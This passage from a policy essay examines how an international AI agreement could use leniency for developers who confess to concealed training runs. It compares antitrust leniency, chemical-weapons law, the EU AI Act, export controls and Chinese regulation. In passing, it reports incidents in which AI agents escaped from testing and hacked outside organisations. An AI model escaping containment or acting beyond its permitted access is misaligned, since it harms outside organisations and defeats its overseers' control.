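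The IAEA's Board took account of the tiny quantities and South Korea's cooperation. South Korea's alliance with the United States may also have helped. An opposition group exposed Iran's much larger programme in 2002, and Iran's case went to the Security Council in 2006. The two cases differ too much to show how much difference confession made. South Korea was treated gently, but nobody had guaranteed this in advance, and Hammond thought leniency depended on such guarantees.

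An AI agreement could deliberately use a deadline like South Korea's to offer leniency. Each time inspectors gained new powers, states would have perhaps 180 days to declare past training runs above the limit without penalty, if they deleted the models and identified anyone else who had taken part. A state would have a reason to use the offer only if it expected the new powers to expose its past runs.

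The offer of leniency would matter less to the United States or China if they kept the vetoes that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives them. Each would still have to worry about trade restrictions or an attack by the other, so to be useful, the promise would have to bind the rival as well as the Council. The best opportunity might come after a change of government, when new leaders could reveal a forbidden project and blame it on their predecessors.

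## Relying on national enforcers

An AI body without prisons or the power to fine could rely on its member states for both. A treaty could require each state to punish breaches, let the body refer cases to national prosecutors, and commit those prosecutors to honour any immunity the body granted. States have often agreed to criminalise treaty breaches, but they seldom agree to be bound by immunity granted by others.

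### Turning a breach into a crime

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, or any of its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids. The organisation that oversees the convention inspects chemical plants but can't prosecute anyone. An AI agreement could require its members to make concealed training runs a crime in the same way. Covering citizens abroad would matter because a developer might send its engineers to a country outside the agreement.

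Such a duty can take years to have any effect. In 2003 the convention's members adopted an action plan because so many of them still lacked the required laws. National courts also decide what the crime covers. Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the American law that implements the convention after she put toxic chemicals on the mailbox and door handles of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014 because it did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a local assault. If courts in different countries read an AI offence differently, a developer might not know which charges it needed immunity from.

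Cases referred to national enforcers may not be prosecuted. The European Union's anti-fraud office, OLAF, investigates misuse of EU money but has to leave prosecution to national authorities. In 2019 the EU's auditors reported that fewer than half of OLAF's investigations had led to prosecution, partly because its evidence reached prosecutors late. In the worked example, that rate would be too low to make confession worthwhile. The EU has since set up a European Public Prosecutor's Office, which brings fraud cases itself in the courts of participating states.

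A state can also add criminal penalties on its own. The Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which the US Congress passed in 2020, allows up to ten years in prison for people who conspire to influence major international competitions through doping. It exempts athletes and targets the coaches, doctors, officials and suppliers around them. It applies abroad if Americans are competing and the event has certain commercial links to the United States.

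The first person convicted under the Act was Eric Lira, a Texas therapist who had supplied drugs to the Nigerian sprinter Blessing Okagbare before the Tokyo Olympics. Sports authorities banned Okagbare for ten years, but they had little power over a supplier with no sporting career to lose. Lira pleaded guilty and in 2024 received three months in prison. A country could use a similar law against people who supplied chips or cloud computing for a forbidden training run.

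WADA had opposed the Act. It warned that overlapping national laws could discourage informers, because someone who had made a deal with the sports authorities might still face an American prosecutor.

### What Brussels can do to a developer

The EU's AI Act is the main law that lets a regulator punish the developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission says that since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models, require them to reduce risks, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* of the Act (European Commission) sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding information, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts it at 1%.

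For a developer with a turnover of $5 billion, 3% is $150 million. Confessing cost $250 million in the worked example, so this developer would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. The fine could reach the necessary $625 million only if turnover were at least about $21 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a turnover well above that, and Christoph puts its maximum fine at more than €9 billion. Having to withdraw a model from Europe might cost a developer more than the fine, unless it used the model only internally.

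The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when they are building one of the most advanced models, so hiding a large training run could break the law, even though the Act doesn't cap the size of a run. It is less clear how far the law applies before a model goes on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question about AI agents that had escaped from testing and hacked outside organisations.

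The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were involved in the hacking incidents. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). As of early December, no fine under these powers is known.

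A developer gets some credit for cooperating. If it offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, and must take them into account when setting a fine. But confessing is neither required for this credit nor enough to guarantee it. The Act treats self-reporting as a factor when national regulators fine other AI companies, but Article 101, which covers fines for developers of general-purpose models, doesn't mention it. A regulation on how the Commission conducts these cases took effect on 10 August. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers access to the file, confidentiality and time limits, but not immunity.

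The Commission isn't obliged to fine anyone, so it could presumably spare a developer that confessed. But a lawyer couldn't promise a client that it would, and American firms faced much the same uncertainty before 1993. The office might also struggle to handle many confessions. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

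### Export controls, state laws and the White House accord

American export-control law has heavier penalties and a clearer reward for confessing. People who deliberately break it can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Commerce Department can fine a company twice the value of an illegal transaction and cut it off from American exports. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying disk drives to the Chinese company Huawei after rival drive makers had stopped.

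If a company reports its own violation to the Commerce Department, the department generally halves the maximum it uses to calculate the civil penalty. Deliberately not reporting a significant violation counts against the company. A company that reports someone else's violation can earn credit toward a later case of its own. In criminal cases, the 2024 policy of the Justice Department's National Security Division was normally to offer a non-prosecution agreement and no fine to a company that confessed, unless there were aggravating circumstances. Neither department requires a company to report before an accomplice does, so a company that acted alone can also benefit.

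However, a company that told only the Commerce Department did not normally qualify for the Justice Department's offer, although both departments belong to the same government. Export controls also cover only part of what an AI body would care about. They could catch a developer that smuggled chips for a forbidden run, but not an American developer that used chips it had bought legally at home.

State laws apply more directly to developers but carry small fines. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's, due to take effect in January 2027, allows $3 million for repeat violations. California also requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. A technician who noticed an undeclared run might not qualify.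 The future of these laws is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

AI companies' newest commitments at federal level are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by that date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

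Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority will receive the audits or punish a company that breaks its word. The accord therefore has no penalty that an AI body could offer to waive. The auditors could still make exposure more likely if they came across a forbidden run and were free to report it. But they may not be looking for one, because the promised controls are meant to stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

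### China's power over its own developers

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires the main public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. It can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. These rules don't apply to models that developers keep for their own use, and no Chinese law is known to limit the size of a training run. The highest fine under China's amended cybersecurity law is 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

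Chinese regulators have punished technology companies far more heavily under other laws. In 2021 the antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The Cyberspace Administration kept the ride-hailing company Didi's apps out of Chinese app stores for about 18 months, and in 2022 fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) over its handling of data. Sanctions that large would be more than enough to make confession worthwhile in the worked example.

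China's general law on administrative penalties also requires regulators to impose a lighter penalty on an offender who admits a violation that the regulators didn't know about. This could help a developer that had deceived its government, but the law doesn't guarantee immunity, and Chinese officials have wide discretion.

### Why separate enforcers may hear fewer confessions

If several of these enforcers could punish the same breach, a developer might confess to one and hide the rest from the others. *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation* (Choi and Gerlach, 2010) models two firms that fix prices in two countries. Each country has its own antitrust authority, which occasionally receives a lead and opens an investigation. Both firms then decide whether to confess. The first to confess gets immunity and the other pays the full fine. If neither confesses,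 the authority has a fixed chance of proving its case. A convicted cartel must stop for the current period but can resume in the next.

When the authorities share nothing, firms that collude in both countries confess less than firms that collude in only one. Invented figures that fit the model show why. Suppose collusion earns each firm 50 per period in each country and the fine is 550. Each country has a 10% chance of opening an investigation in any period, and half of all investigations succeed. Firms value a profit in the next period at 90% of the same profit now.

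In a single country, a firm that stays silent during an investigation expects to lose 250 in that period. If both firms stay silent, they can keep colluding, but that future collusion is worth only 180 to each, so each would rather confess.

If both countries are investigating, silence in both would cost each firm 500 to preserve a future worth 360, so it wouldn't last. But the firms can agree to confess in one country and stay silent in the other. A firm that broke this agreement would avoid an expected loss of 250 in the second country but lose future collusion in both, worth about 358. Neither firm breaks the agreement, so one authority gets a confession and the other has to prove its case without one. If only one country is investigating, the firms stay silent there too, by the same calculation.

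Choi and Gerlach then let the authorities share leads and evidence from their own investigations, while keeping confessions confidential. This makes detection and conviction more likely, so firms confess more and form fewer cartels. Sharing the confessions as well has mixed effects. The table shows what each firm can expect in a period when both countries investigate, using a fine of 200.

| What both firms do | Investigations succeed 30% of the time | Investigations succeed 50% of the time |
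|---|---|---|
| Confess to neither authority | −155 | −275 |
| Confess to one, which keeps it confidential | −125 | −175 |
| Confess to one, which shares it | −300 | −300 |
| Confess to both | −200 | −200 |

If confessions stay confidential, the firms do best in both columns by confessing to one authority. If the authorities share confessions, that option becomes the worst in the table. Each firm still has an even chance of immunity from the authority it confessed to, but the other authority uses the confession to convict them both. The firms then confess to both authorities if investigations succeed half the time. They say nothing if investigations succeed only 30% of the time, so the authorities lose the one confession they would have received under confidentiality.

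Sharing confessions is therefore most likely to backfire when investigators are weak and fines are low, and a new AI body would probably have both. The US Antitrust Division has long refused to give foreign authorities information from a leniency applicant without the applicant's consent. Hammond called this policy a "necessary inducement" in a 2003 speech that Choi and Gerlach quote.

Confidentiality also has a drawback. In the 1990s, American and Canadian authorities investigated an iron pipe cartel at the same time. One company pleaded guilty in Canada in return for a lower fine, while the American investigation ended for lack of evidence.

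The model assumes that the two countries are identical and that a shared confession always leads to a conviction. It also leaves out damages claims and the cost of dealing with several authorities. A developer that had acted alone would have no partner to coordinate its silence with, but it would still hesitate to confess to one government if another could use the confession against it.

### Why leniency applications fell

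If separate enforcers and damages claims caused the fall in leniency applications after 2015, an AI agreement would need to deal with both. But Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency* (2019), a collection of articles from the middle of the decline, shows how much specialists disagreed about its causes.

Damages are a plausible cause of the decline in Europe, where a 2014 directive made it easier for victims to sue. The directive tried to protect firms that had received immunity: they normally have to compensate only their own direct and indirect customers, and claimants can't obtain their confession statements. But American firms already faced triple damages in the years when leniency was most successful, so damages alone can't explain the American decline. John Taladay argued that the 2004 law limiting an applicant's damages had done little, because firms couldn't be sure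 of the benefit before trial and most civil cases never reach trial.

A firm in a global cartel may also need immunity in many jurisdictions. More than 80 had leniency programmes by 2019, according to Christian Ritz and Lorenz Marx. However, programmes had been spreading for two decades before applications fell, so their number doesn't explain the timing of the fall well.

Klawiter put much of the blame in the United States on the Division itself. He thought defence lawyers had lost confidence in how it applied its policy, and he wanted the two sides to settle their disagreements. Joan-Ramon Borrell and colleagues argued, more optimistically, that leniency first exposes existing cartels and then discourages new ones, eventually leaving fewer to report.

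Nobody has separated these effects convincingly. The partial recovery after 2021 suggests that damages and multiple filings were not the whole problem, since firms still faced both. Even so, an AI body could avoid these obstacles more easily than antitrust enforcers can, because it would design its system before dozens of countries had set up their own.

### One confession for every enforcer

Under the simplest design, a developer would confess once, to the AI body. If the developer met the conditions, the body would issue a certificate of immunity, and every participating enforcer would have to honour it.

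Even the European Union has no such arrangement for cartels. The delivery company DHL was the first to report a freight cartel to the European Commission, and it also filed a short application with Italy's competition authority. The Italian authority decided that this application did not cover road freight, so it gave immunity for that part to a competitor, Schenker, and fined DHL. The European Court of Justice held in 2016 that a national authority did not have to follow an application made to the Commission.

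Europe has gone further in ordinary criminal law. Under the Schengen agreement, which removed most border checks between its members, once one member has closed a person's case for good, the others can't prosecute that person for the same acts. In 2003 the European Court of Justice applied this rule to a man who had settled a drugs case with Dutch prosecutors and then faced charges in Germany. States can therefore bind themselves to honour a deal a foreign prosecutor has made, at least if they trust one another's legal systems.

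For AI, the promise would have to cover every authority that could punish the developer, including criminal prosecutors, AI regulators and export-control agencies. In the United States it would also have to bind the states, and a treaty alone may not do that. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the convictions of José Medellín and other Mexican prisoners, because the police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the ruling did not bind Texas without an act of Congress, and Texas executed Medellín. State and federal officials could likewise disregard a certificate from an AI body unless Congress had passed a law requiring them to respect it.

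The EU would probably have to amend the AI Act and bind its member states' prosecutors. China would have to include its security agencies, which might otherwise charge a developer with revealing state secrets. Countries would also have to decide how to handle private lawsuits. They could let victims recover their actual losses, but no more, from a developer that had confessed.

### If one enforcer refuses

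Suppose four enforcers in the worked example could each impose a quarter of the $1,000 million sanction. If all four honour the certificate, confessing costs the developer $250 million, which is less than the $400 million it expects to lose by staying silent. If one enforcer refuses and uses the confession to collect its $250 million, confessing costs $500 million, so the developer stays silent.

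Confessing can still save the developer money if the AI body keeps the confession from the enforcer that refused. If that enforcer has only a 40% chance of learning of the breach another way, the developer would pay it $100 million on average. Confessing would then cost $350 million, which is still less than staying silent would cost. The scheme fails once that chance reaches 60%.

Such secrecy would be impossible if the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treated confessions like whistleblowers' reports, which the United States and China see in full. An enforcer that wouldn't grant full immunity might still promise not to use the confession or any evidence it led to, while remaining free to prosecute with evidence it had found independently. American courts have long applied a similar rule when federal prosecutors want to charge someone whom a state has compelled to testify.

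Shared immunity wouldn't make up for weak detection. In Choi and Gerlach's model, the firms' expected loss would be 200, as shown in the table, whether they confessed once for immunity in both countries or confessed to both authorities. The firms would still do better to say nothing when investigations succeed only 30% of the time. The certificate would remove the risk of prosecution elsewhere and the burden of filing several applications, but developers would still need a reason to fear exposure.

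Developers might also use a broad certificate to hide something worse. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, found that some leniency rules could tempt firms that fix the prices of several products to form "sacrificial cartels" in minor products and report them, which makes conviction less likely in the valuable ones. A developer could similarly report a small forbidden run to draw attention away from a larger one. The AI body could limit the certificate to the runs the developer had disclosed, and cancel it if the developer had hidden others. Marx and colleagues suggested investigating a firm's other products more closely once one cartel comes to light, but warned that this makes firms less willing to confess.

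### Could the United States carry the scheme?

One powerful enforcer can prompt firms to confess to other enforcers too. The lawyer Margaret Bloom found that nearly half of the European Commission's cartel cases from 2000 onwards involved an earlier or simultaneous leniency application in the United States, according to Marx and colleagues. Bloom thought that fear of American criminal penalties was driving these applications. She also thought that many firms would not have applied in the United States if they couldn't also have obtained leniency in Europe, where they would otherwise have faced heavy fines.

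The United States might have similar influence over AI because of its hold on the chip supply. Suppose it could impose $800 million of the $1,000 million sanction. If it alone offered immunity, and other countries had a 40% chance of finding out for themselves, confessing would cost a developer $330 million and still be worthwhile. If every country except the United States offered immunity, confessing would cost $570 million and the leniency scheme would fail.

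Other countries might not accept a scheme that relied so heavily on a single country. In 2024, American officials used the Rodchenkov Act to investigate how 23 Chinese swimmers had avoided suspension after testing positive for a banned heart drug. WADA had accepted China's explanation that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food. The International Olympic Committee saw the investigation as a threat to WADA's authority. When the committee awarded the 2034 Winter Olympics to Salt Lake City that July, it added a clause that let it take the Games away if the United States undermined WADA. The United States later withheld its annual payment to WADA.

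Critics of the Act had already complained that it left out American professional leagues and college sport. An AI scheme would face the same objection if American prosecutors pursued Chinese developers but went easy on American ones. China has ordered companies not to cooperate with European investigations, and it could also forbid them to cooperate with the AI body if it came to see that body as an arm of the US government.

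The body could reduce this risk by deciding who qualified for immunity, under the same rules for every developer. American agencies would have to honour a certificate they had no part in granting, even when it went to a Chinese company they wanted to punish, and Chinese agencies would have to do the same for American companies. Neither government has accepted such an obligation for AI, and the White House accord leaves enforcement to the companies.
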